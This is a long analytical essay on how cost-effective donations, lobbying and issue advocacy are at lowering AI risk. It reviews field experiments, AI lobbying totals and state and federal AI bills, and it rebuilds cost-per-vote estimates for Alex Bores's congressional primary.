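Bergan expects calls to have less effect on well-publicised issues that divide the parties, which is a good reason not to assume that 22 calls would move 12% of legislators on a major AI bill that companies were also lobbying on. Competition from other lobbying does not explain why the veteran failed, since nobody outside the experiment was lobbying on the veterans' bills. It better explains why the trade association's emails failed, because dozens of colleges were already meeting legislators about student aid and one more email had little to add.

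All three lobbyists in the null experiments had strong relationships in the legislature, so a lack of relationships does not explain the null results. But an experiment that randomises one extra contact cannot measure the value of a relationship, because legislators in the control group know the lobbyist too. *Writing Your Representatives* similarly objects that these lobbyists contacted each legislator only once or twice, while lobbying is commonly thought to depend on relationships that take years to build.

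The closest thing to a trial of sustained pressure is an experiment on local alcohol policy, described by Magee, that Alexander Wagenaar led in 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Over two and a half years, organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents to press for limits on alcohol sales to young people. Police, shops and the sponsors of local events changed their practices as a result. But a shop or police department is easier to reach than a legislature, and few donors give enough to pay organisers for that long.

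The 95% confidence interval for the veteran's effect runs from −5.3 to 2.9 points, which rules out effects as large as those in the positive studies (12 points in Michigan and 5 points in Zelizer's first briefings). The experiments with tweets are less informative because they could easily have missed a 60% increase from a base of 3%, which is less than 2 points.

Low statistical power may instead have exaggerated the positive results. An estimate of 12 points is statistically significant only if its standard error is about 6 points or less. If the true effect were 3 points and the standard error were 6, a positive estimate would be significant only if chance raised it to about 12, four times the true effect. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so published estimates from small studies tend to be too large.

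Who contacts the legislator probably best explains the rest of the disagreement. Legislators can learn something about their next election from a constituent's call or a poll of the district, but from a college's report they mainly learn what the college wants. In an experiment by Yan (2020), which Camp and colleagues cite, calls from an interest group's staff did not make legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In a survey described in *Writing Your Representatives*, senior congressional staff also rated personal messages from constituents above lobbyists' visits, though they have an obvious reason to tell the public so. The dinner experiment does not fit this explanation, because an office learns nothing about its voters from dinner with a lobbyist.

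The experiments that found no effect also began late, after the bills were written. Lobbyists may have more influence when they help draft a bill or persuade a committee chair to take it up. The study of university earmarks suggested that lobbying works through members of the right committee, but the experiment with the trade association left out legislators in key committee posts. Camp and colleagues therefore have good evidence against sending a report to every legislator, but much weaker evidence against working closely with the few people who control a bill.

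### The cost of a vote

Suppose a group copies the Michigan campaign and pays $10 for each call that reaches a legislator, an invented price. It costs $220 to generate 22 calls. If they raise the chance that the legislator votes for the bill by 12 percentage points, then:

Cost per additional vote = $220 ÷ 0.12 ≈ $1,830

The null studies tested information from lobbyists, not calls from constituents, so they do not directly contradict this. But if calls work no better than the veteran's meetings did, their effect is probably below 3 points and could be zero.

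| Effect of 22 calls | Cost per additional vote | Votes from a $3,500 gift |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points, as in Michigan | $1,830 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 points, the upper limit for the veteran's meetings | $7,590 | 0.5 |
| No effect | No amount would be enough | 0 |

A donor who thinks the first and last rows are equally likely should expect an effect of 6 points, at about $3,670 per vote. A group with an active membership could generate messages for less. Magee describes an experiment by Hahrie Han in which 3.7% of an organisation's members signed a pledge after a standard email, compared with 11% when the email quoted their own earlier comments. Calling a legislator takes more effort than signing a pledge, but a personal request might also persuade more members to call.

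One or two more votes rarely change a result. *Writing Your Representatives* combines effects smaller than those Bergan found with records of how close votes in Congress have been. Its median estimates are 17,000 messages to change one outcome in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. At $10 each, 350 messages would cost $3,500 and have about a 2% chance of changing a result in Michigan and a 1 in 6,300 chance in Congress.

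The estimate for Congress is much more of a guess, because none of these experiments measured votes there. The essay scales up the Michigan figure by population, then doubles it because Congress gets more attention from advocates. Members of Congress were receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so 22 more would hardly stand out. Kang's formula for energy lobbying implied that $3,500 would raise a policy's chance of becoming law by only about one in 600,000, nearly a hundred times less than the essay's estimate. Part of that gap exists because a bill that wins one close vote can still fail later. The rest is a reason to doubt that Bergan's results would hold in Congress.

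## Issue advocacy, public opinion and the record of AI bills

Legislators in the field experiments seemed to respond more to constituents than to lobbyists, so a donor might prefer to pay to change constituents' opinions. Issue advocacy tries to do this without asking anyone to vote for a candidate. It lowers the risk from AI only if the spending changes opinion and that change then affects policy. Researchers have tested whether spending changes opinion in good experiments, but their evidence that opinion affects policy is mostly correlational, and the recent fights over AI bills add a few cases.

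### Whether spending changes opinion

Persuasion about candidates usually fades within weeks, but opinions on issues can change for longer. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla studied canvassers in Miami who talked with voters for about ten minutes about transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different. A comparison group talked about recycling. Three months later, voters in the first group still felt warmer towards transgender people than the comparison group did. They were also more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after seeing arguments against the law. The study was small, with only 501 voters.

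Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) helps explain why this worked. In three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first experiment, canvassers who only made arguments about immigration had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters without judgment, the conversations had an effect that lasted at least four months.

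That effect was 0.08 standard deviations. If a population is evenly split on a policy and people's views follow a bell curve, a shift of this size moves about 3 in 100 people from opposing the policy to supporting it. At the $10 per conversation assumed earlier for turnout canvassing, a $3,500 gift would pay for 350 conversations and win about 11 supporters. The number might be lower for AI, because both studies dealt with prejudice against a group of people, and people who oppose safety tests for AI models probably have other reasons.

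Written arguments reach people more cheaply. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned several thousand people, including congressional staff and other policy professionals, to read an opinion article or nothing. Readers moved towards the writer's position, and about half of the effect remained a month later. The researchers estimated that changing one mind cost between 50 cents and $3. This estimate assumes that newspaper readers read as attentively as people in an experiment. A donor also can't buy unlimited space on opinion pages at this price.

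News coverage can change how much people talk about an issue. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small news outlets. A few outlets at a time agreed to cover the same policy area, and the researchers randomly chose which of two consecutive weeks the articles would appear in. Over the chosen week, the articles produced about 13,000 additional social media posts on the subject, equal to 63% of a single day's volume, or an average increase of 9% a day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction of the articles. People who post about policy are not typical voters, so opinion among all voters may have moved less.

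Few randomised studies have tested messages about AI risk, and most measured opinion straight after people saw the message. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or praised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. Throughout, people were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. These results are evidence against the common objection that talk of extinction crowds out other problems, but they don't show that the worry lasts or leads people to contact legislators.

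Most Americans may already think government should regulate AI. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 97% supported regulation. Such a broad question doesn't show where people disagree about the rules, and those who told the pollster they support regulation may never think about it again. Still, raising general support above 97% would do little to change the politics of AI.

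### Whether policy follows opinion

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared public opinion with what the federal government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. The government adopted about 30% of the changes that a narrow majority wanted, and only about 43% of even those with 80% support. After accounting for the preferences of affluent people and organised interests, Gilens and Page found that the average citizen had almost no separate influence.

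That last result is less solid than you might expect from how well known it is. Affluent and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these policies, so the finding depends on the cases where they disagreed. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that in those cases the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Politicians may also have persuaded the public to support policies they already intended to pass, in which case opinion would predict policy without having caused it.

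In the first pair of figures, a 28-point rise in support (from 52% to 80%) goes with a 13-point rise in the chance of adoption, or just under half a point for each point of opinion. One percentage point of American adults is about 2.7 million people. If persuading each person costs $4 (the highest op-ed estimate, in 2026 dollars) and half of the effect lasts, changing national opinion by one point would cost about $22 million. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a $3,500 gift would raise the chance of adoption by about one in 1.3 million. That is about half the one in 600,000 from Kang's formula for energy lobbying, and the evidence for it is weaker.

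Public attention to an issue may affect policy more than public agreement does. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion in every state on 39 policies, such as abortion rules and health care. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that get a lot of public attention. One likely reason is that legislators risk little by ignoring the majority on an obscure issue, because few voters will find out.

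Most people already favour rules for AI, so this suggests spending to draw attention to the issue rather than to persuade. But donors can't control which AI problems people notice. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes public worries about jobs, electricity prices, water use, learning and loneliness, as well as threats to human existence. If a campaign draws more attention to AI, a legislator could respond by restricting data centres, as many voters want, and do nothing about dangerous models.

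A donor can also try to make a legislator feel watched by funding issue advertisements in that legislator's district. Richard Hall and Molly Reynolds (2012), in *Targeted Issue Advertising and Legislative Strategy*, studied how interest groups choose the districts for these advertisements. They treat the advertising as a form of lobbying, in which a group speaks to a member's constituents to change what the member does in Congress.

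Their study explains where groups advertise but can't easily show how many votes the advertisements win. Suppose a group advertises in the districts of ten undecided members, and five vote its way. If undecided members would split evenly without any advertising, the advertising gained no votes, even though the group can name five apparent successes. Advertisements are expensive for a small donor. At the average price of an airing in 2016, adjusted for inflation, $3,500 buys about four. Sending legislators a poll of their own districts is cheaper and affected votes in New Mexico, but it works only if they look at it.

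### What companies and safety groups spend on lobbying

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) that works on catastrophic risk, spent $310,000 on lobbying, and 11 technology firms spent over $105 million. The ratio of about 340 to one is a poor measure of the balance of lobbying on AI, though donors often compare the two figures.

Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 large technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than the same organisations spent a year earlier. This total and the 2025 figure of $105 million a year probably cover different firms, so comparing them does not show that spending has fallen.

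Lobbying spending by AI developers is growing fastest, from a small base. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter, both records at the time, according to filings reported in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Both spent more in the second quarter. In the third, POGO counted $7.5 million in lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, up 61% from a year earlier. Meta still spent the most of any large technology firm, at $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

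| Organisation | Period | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July–September 2026 | $7.5 million | POGO |
| Alphabet | April–June 2026 | $5.3 million | Issue One |
| Microsoft | April–June 2026 | $3 million | Issue One |
| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | Issue One |
| Nvidia | April–June 2026 | $1.25 million | Issue One |
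| OpenAI | April–June 2026 | $1.2 million | Issue One |

POGO reports that the three companies' spending rose by 23% in the third quarter, which implies about $6.1 million in the second, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. The two organisations must be counting differently, so combining their numbers would not give donors a reliable trend.

Each company's total covers every issue it lobbied on. In the second quarter, Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency, and OpenAI's worked on copyright and cloud computing, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). If a fifth of the $41.8 million half-year total concerned AI (a made-up share for illustration), AI lobbying would account for $8.4 million.

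Counts of lobbying by issue have the opposite problem. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). But much of that came from clients outside the AI industry, some of which were probably seeking government contracts or data-centre permits. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. That was 26% of the total, up from 11% in 2020, but these lobbyists also work on many other issues.

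AI safety groups together spend more than $310,000, which is still the latest full-year figure in circulation for the Action Fund alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI rules, has spent $2.81 million since April 2024, according to the lobbying news site Legis1. That is over $1 million a year. Some groups spend far less. In a U.S. Senate disclosure for the second quarter of 2026, one lobbying firm reported $30,000 from American Security Fund, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety and biosecurity.

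A safety group also has to spread its money across many bills. One federal *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed over "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", names seven lobbyists, two of them former members of Congress. They worked on 18 named bills, including defence and spending bills and others on chip exports, whistleblowers and incident reporting. Even if a donor knew the group's budget, the filing would not show how much went to each bill.

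The largest sum on the safety side has no separate figure for lobbying. Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) behind the super PACs that supported Bores, said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That money has to pay for elections and public campaigns as well as lobbying. Federal filings also don't cover state lobbying. In Nebraska, for example, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists within days of each other in January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*.

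Anthropic also doesn't fit a division into industry and safety, since it spends more on lobbying than OpenAI but has supported several safety bills. The Anthropic and Public First totals contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The opponents of regulation probably have much more money, though.

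### The record of AI bills

#### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two other nonprofits sponsored the bill, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Both houses passed it by wide margins in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

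Outsiders don't know what each side spent on SB 1047, because California's disclosure reports list the bills an organisation lobbied on without dividing the money between them. The companies' lobbying probably made a veto more likely, but Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress and some well-known AI researchers also opposed the bill. Governor Newsom objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. He also vetoed roughly one bill in seven in a typical year, so he could have vetoed this one without a campaign against it.

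The influence of lobbying is easier to trace in the bill's text. Anthropic proposed changes in July 2024, and in August the bill's author, Scott Wiener, dropped a planned state agency and limited the state's power to sue before harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In a case like this, comparing a group's letter with the next draft gives better evidence of its influence than the bill's final outcome does.

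After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend rules. In June 2025 they recommended transparency rules, and Wiener rewrote SB 53, a narrower bill, to match. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement and no new liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed it, some trade associations opposed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

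The nonprofits that worked on both bills can reasonably claim that SB 1047 put the subject on Newsom's agenda. They can't take full credit for SB 53, because Newsom had commissioned the report and the bill asked companies to do much that they had already promised. The opponents had at least as much money when SB 53 passed as when SB 1047 failed, so the content of the bills explains the different outcomes better than the opponents' spending alone.

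#### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with large majorities in both houses. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The agreement dropped that ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to California's SB 53. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and created a state office to oversee developers.

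Technology companies and investors had pressed Hochul to veto or weaken the act, but nobody has published total spending for either side. The Verge reported that, in one small part of the campaign, the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities, had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on Facebook and Instagram ads against the act, and that the ads may have reached over two million people. Leading the Future spent much more against Bores, but that was after Hochul signed the act.

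The weaker text may be a success for the companies, but Hochul also had her own reasons to copy California. Companies that operate in both states can comply more easily with similar rules, and a law modelled on one already in force is easier to defend. President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws about a week earlier, which made a legal challenge more likely. To credit lobbying with the amendments, we would need to know what Hochul would have accepted without it.

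#### Attempts to override state laws

Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry's main aim in Washington is a single set of national rules that would replace state AI laws. Republican leaders in the House put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their 2025 budget bill, which passed the House by one vote. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

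Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* (2025) reports that eight of the largest technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of that year. The total covers every issue, but it is many times what AI safety groups could have spent. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected to the ban, as did child-safety groups and musicians worried about imitations of their voices. A donor can't credit the Senate vote to a few AI safety lobbyists when so many people with more power wanted the same result.

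The margin also exaggerates how safe the state laws were. A day or two before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed to a five-year compromise. She then withdrew her support, and most of the ban's backers gave up and voted with the majority. A group that helped change Blackburn's mind could have had a large effect, while lobbying the other 98 senators who voted to remove the ban may have had none.

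Supporters of overriding state AI laws tried again in the annual defence bill and failed in December, so Congress rejected the idea twice in 2025, as Legis1 notes. States enacted many AI laws that year. In April 2026 Axios (2026) still called overriding them "a distant goal". Defenders of state laws had the advantage of the status quo throughout.

The industry failed in Congress but still benefited from Trump's December 2025 order, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. The order can't repeal a state law, but it may discourage legislators from proposing one. Because of the order, safety groups also have to spend money on lawsuits and in state capitals to keep what they won in Congress. By July 2026, the industry hoped its election spending would influence a new set of AI bills in Congress,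 according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

#### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law in December. Nvidia, which wanted to sell to China, had lobbied against it. The company's spending on federal lobbying rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

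Donors cite this case more often than any other as proof that lobbying works, and the sequence of events fits that explanation. But Nvidia's opponents on the GAIN AI Act had more money. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy Nvidia's chips for their American data centres, both supported the act, and Anthropic lobbied on it too, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports. Amazon spent $17.9 million on lobbying in 2025 and Microsoft spent $9.4 million, together over five times Nvidia's total. They surely spent little of it on this act, but anyone who explains the result by Nvidia's whole lobbying budget should also count its opponents' whole budgets.

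Nvidia had a more useful advantage in its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who met Trump several times that year. Lobbying totals barely reflect this access. The White House also had its own reasons to oppose the act, since some officials believed that China would develop better chips if it couldn't buy American ones. Days after negotiators dropped the act, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue. Nvidia's additional $4.3 million in lobbying changed nothing if the White House would have blocked the act anyway. If Huang persuaded Trump, his influence was enormous, but a safety group could not have bought it for $4.3 million.

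## Donors' estimates of what a contribution to a candidate buys

Studies of campaign spending estimate average effects across many races. A donor who wants to help one candidate must also guess how close that race will be and how much another dollar will help, given the money already there. Eric Neyman, who had written about political donations for several years, made these guesses for Alex Bores's campaign in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025). He estimated that $85,000 given on 20 October 2025, the day Bores announced his campaign, would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. He estimated that the same increase would cost $105,000 later in 2025.

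### The October model

Whoever won the Democratic primary was almost certain to win the seat, so the model covers only the primary. Neyman first needed the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. A simple version assumes that the winner's margin is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30 percentage points. If the race is very close, Bores has a two-thirds chance of being one of the top two candidates, and he is then as likely to lose as to win:

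Chance of losing by less than one point = 1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or about 1.1%

Neyman preferred a simulation based on expected vote shares of 35% for Micah Lasher, 25% for Bores and 15% for Erik Bottcher, a city council member, with wide uncertainty around each. Bores lost by less than one percentage point in 1.45% of the simulated elections. With an expected 90,000 votes, 1,000 votes is 1.1 points, so the chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 votes was 1.6%.

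The cost of a vote was harder to estimate. Neyman's rule of thumb is that a campaign can win one more vote for $100 in a primary with little media coverage. He had no good source for this, only intuition and numbers that experts mention casually, and he warned readers not to trust it very much. He tripled it for Bores because advertising in New York is expensive and because candidates in such a rich district would raise a lot of money, which makes each further dollar less useful. At $300 per vote, it costs $300,000 to close a gap of 1,000 votes:

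Cost per percentage point = $300,000 ÷ 1.6 ≈ $190,000

The $300 is roughly a cost per net vote. Neyman's footnotes imply that winning over one voter costs $300 to $500, and in a field of several candidates each voter won over adds between one and two net votes.

The $190,000 is the price for a late gift, which mostly buys advertising. Political operatives had told Neyman that early money is worth two to four times as much. He chose a multiplier of 2 for the rest of 2025 and 2.5 for launch day, when the campaign would announce its first fundraising total. He stayed near the bottom of the range because operatives have a reason to make donors hurry. These multipliers lower the price to about $95,000 and $75,000. No study has isolated the effect of early money, so the multipliers are based on what operatives believe, and the launch-day multiplier accounts for 60% of the estimated value of a gift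 made that day.

A successful launch might also provoke Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network. Neyman thought there was an 80% chance that it would oppose Bores anyway, and that it would then spend $300,000 more if he raised an extra $1 million. He added a 5% chance that the extra $1 million would draw the network into a race it would otherwise have ignored, at a cost of about $2 million. He assumed that a super PAC's dollar does a quarter as much as an early gift:

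Share of the gift's effect lost = (0.80 × $300,000 + 0.05 × $2 million) ÷ 4 ÷ $1 million = 8.5%

He rounded this up to 10%, which produces the final prices of $85,000 and $105,000.

At one point Neyman writes that he divides $210,000 by the early-money multipliers, but his results of $75,000 and $95,000 are right only if he divided $190,000. The $210,000 may come from a draft that applied the 10% discount first, since $190,000 ÷ 0.9 is about $210,000. The slip doesn't change the final prices.

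A rough check suggests that those prices were too low. Bores raised $2.2 million in 2025, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). At $105,000 per point, that would have bought 21 points, slightly more than the entire 20% chance of winning that Neyman gave him in October. A candidate without money has almost no chance, so money could account for much of the 20%, but his record and union support must have contributed too. Neyman was pricing only an additional gift, which can be worth more than the average one if it makes an underdog competitive, though each further dollar usually adds less.

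Donors could give $7,000 on launch day, but Bores could spend the second $3,500 only in the general election. Neyman considered the second half the better bargain. Its only benefit would be to raise the fundraising total that Bores could announce, and that benefit made up 50% to 60% of an early gift's value. But the campaign would have to return the second $3,500 if Bores lost the primary, which Neyman thought 80% likely, so its expected cost was $700. Per dollar of expected cost, the second half was 2.5 to 3 times as effective as the first. This assumes that money Bores could not spend in the primary would impress endorsers as much as money he could.

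### Ranges instead of single numbers

Neyman gave a 50% chance that the true launch-day price was between $40,000 and $170,000 per point. Michael Dickens, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of charitable giving, rebuilt the model and replaced most of its single numbers with ranges. The middle half of his results runs from $36,000 to $380,000 per point. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, compared with about four times for Neyman's.

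Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the cost per vote. Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for published figures and found Neyman's guess reasonable, but the top of his own middle range for the cost per vote was ten times the bottom. His range for the early-money multiplier was much narrower, from 1.33 to 3. If donors knew the cost per vote exactly, the top of the middle half of the results would probably be only two or three times the bottom. Dickens thought that another five to ten hours of reading would allow more confidence in the figure.

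Such a wide range also means that a gift's expected effect is larger than the midpoint price would imply. Suppose a point is equally likely to cost $36,000 or $380,000. A $3,500 gift then buys either 0.097 or 0.009 points, for an average of 0.053. That is what the gift would buy at a known price of $66,000 per point, well below the midpoint of $208,000. The case for giving therefore depends mostly on the chance that the price is low. Ruling out the lower price would cut the expected effect to about a sixth, while ruling out the higher one would nearly double it.

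Dickens suspected that 10% was too small a discount for opposing spending, but he kept his range centred on it. He treated super PAC money as less valuable partly because he mistakenly believed that super PACs can't directly advertise for or against particular candidates. By April 2026, the super PAC Leading the Future had spent about $2.5 million on advertisements attacking Bores, according to *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. Super PACs do pay more for airtime, so their money still buys less advertising, but a donor who corrects the mistake should probably use a discount larger than 10%.

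The attacks could also have backfired, which would have made a gift that provoked them more valuable. By April, Neyman believed the attacks had raised Bores's chances by winning him favourable coverage, though the polls could not show whether they had.

### The April update

Two months before the primary, Neyman estimated that $3,500 would win Bores about five votes and raise his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. That is $700 per vote and roughly $350,000 per point, about four times the launch-day price. His explanation for the difference fits in one line:

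$85,000 × 2.5 (no early-money bonus) × 2.5 (less effect per dollar) ÷ 1.5 (closer race) ≈ $350,000

Neyman had urged donors to give on launch day because he expected the early-money bonus to disappear, but he had not expected the drop in effect per dollar. Bores had raised somewhat more than he predicted and outside groups were spending far more, so an additional advertisement would achieve less. He had also become slightly more sceptical about campaign spending in general. But the race had stayed close, so he now thought a defeat by fewer than 1,000 votes was about 1.5 times as likely as he had before. Without the early-money bonus, the October price would have been about $210,000, so the loss of that bonus explains more of the increase than his revised views do.

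Even $350,000 may be too low for a gift in the final weeks, because outside groups spent over $350 for each vote cast. The television studies found that additional advertising keeps most of its effect as spending rises, but few of the races they covered are likely to have had this much spending per voter.

Neyman recommended that supporters volunteer instead of donating if they valued their time at less than $100 an hour. He guessed that phone calls and canvassing would win one net vote for every 5 to 10 hours, and that talking to acquaintances in the district might win one per hour.

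The lower value of a gift matters especially to donors who may want a federal job, because contributions are public. In October Neyman guessed that a record of giving to Democrats had a 10% chance of keeping a technical AI safety researcher out of a government post. He put a typical researcher's chance of wanting such a post at 5% to 10%, and the good they would do in it at 1% to 3% of the good of electing Bores. At the top of both ranges, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.03, or 0.03% of the value of electing Bores. A $7,000 launch-day gift was worth about 0.08% of that value, but a $3,500 gift in April was worth only 0.01%. Neyman also counted future gifts to similar candidates, which triples the benefit, but even the tripled benefit of an April gift would only have equalled the loss.

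### Rerunning the model with published costs per vote

Estimates from field experiments and television studies can replace Neyman's rule of thumb for the cost of a vote. The table uses these estimates but keeps his 1.6% chance of a narrow defeat and his 10% discount for opposing spending. The first price column uses the cost per net vote unadjusted, the next triples it for New York, as Neyman did, and the last also applies his launch-day multiplier of 2.5.

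| Cost per net vote | Cost per point, late gift | Late gift, tripled for New York | Launch-day gift, tripled for New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: $37, one letter in a quiet House primary, from Gerber's experiment | $26,000 | $77,000 | $31,000 |
| Neyman's guess: $100 | $69,000 | $208,000 | $83,000 |
| Middle: $180, television in House general elections, from Sides and colleagues | $125,000 | $375,000 | $150,000 |
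| High: $585, House challengers' spending, reduced after Levitt | $406,000 | $1,219,000 | $488,000 |

The low figure is hard to believe for the Bores race because it comes from an uncompetitive primary. The high figure comes from rematches and may be too pessimistic for a newcomer.

The middle figure has the best evidence, although it comes from general elections. Votes should be cheaper in a primary, but a crowded field raises the cost per net vote. It is reasonable to assume these two effects roughly cancel. Raising the chance of winning by one percentage point then costs $375,000 in late gifts, close to Neyman's April estimate, or $150,000 in launch-day gifts, nearly twice his October estimate. A late gift of $3,500 raises the chance of winning by about one in 11,000.

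Tripling the cost is also a guess. Neyman attributed a factor of about two to New York's advertising prices, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for the large amount of money in the race. A quick search had suggested that television advertising costs ten times as much there as elsewhere, but he assumed that a campaign would mostly use other kinds of advertising.

The prices in the table depend less on the chance of a close race than on the cost per vote, for which published estimates differ by a factor of 16. Replacing the simulation with the simple 1-in-90 calculation raises every price by about 30%, and using the higher chance Neyman used in April lowers every price by a third.

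In a reply to a comment on his October post, Neyman guessed that an extra vote in a toss-up general election costs $2,500 in television advertising. He reasoned that most voters have already chosen a side. His figure is nine to eighteen times the $140 to $280 per net vote that the television studies imply for Congress. A donor who accepted his guess would dismiss close general elections too quickly.

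### What Bores's defeat says about the forecast

Bores lost by about four percentage points, or roughly 4,000 votes. A $3,500 gift could not have closed that gap, but this doesn't show that Neyman's model was wrong, because he had put the chance of a defeat by fewer than 1,000 votes at only 1.6%. Testing a forecast like this would take hundreds of similar ones. If he had made the same forecast for 600 races, about ten should have ended in such a narrow defeat.

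The defeat itself is also weak evidence. By April, Neyman gave Bores a 30% chance of winning. A defeat would have been only about 1.3 times as likely if his chance had been 10%.

The margin is slight evidence for Neyman's April revision. His October vote shares implied that Bores would finish ten points behind Lasher, but the actual gap was less than half that. Candidates do sometimes lose primaries very narrowly. Lasher lost a New York state Senate primary by 294 votes in 2016, a gap that about $88,000 would have closed at $300 per net vote.

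The election result can't show whether the estimated cost per vote, the most important input, was right, because nobody knows how many votes Bores would have won with less money. At $700 per net vote, another $2.8 million would have closed the gap. But with so much money already in the race, the cost per net vote could have risen well above $700 before the campaign had spent the extra $2.8 million.

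### From a seat in Congress to lower risk

Neyman also estimated that electing Bores would lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, by about 1 in 5,000:

5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

The 5% is his estimate of how much lower the risk would be if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI instead of generally unwise ones. He attributes 10% of the government's influence to Congress and assumes that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He then doubles the result to allow for what Bores might do outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary.

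At the prices above, this means a $3,500 gift lowered the risk by about one in 12 million on launch day and one in 50 million in April. These figures are much less certain than the prices, because no experiment or election result provides direct evidence about any of the four inputs.

Congress has 535 members, so 2% of its influence is about eleven times an equal share. Neyman justified this figure by arguing that Bores might be the only member who prioritised AI safety and had any expertise in it. Bores could steer some federal spending towards safety, improve other members' AI bills, and sponsor a major law if the politics became more favourable.

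By late 2026 he would have had more colleagues pressing for action on AI. In September the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate action, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), though Speaker Mike Johnson wanted companies to regulate themselves. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A single advocate adds less when others are already working on the problem. But a member who understands the subject can achieve more when Congress is ready to pass something, so it isn't clear whether the 2% estimate is now too high or too low.

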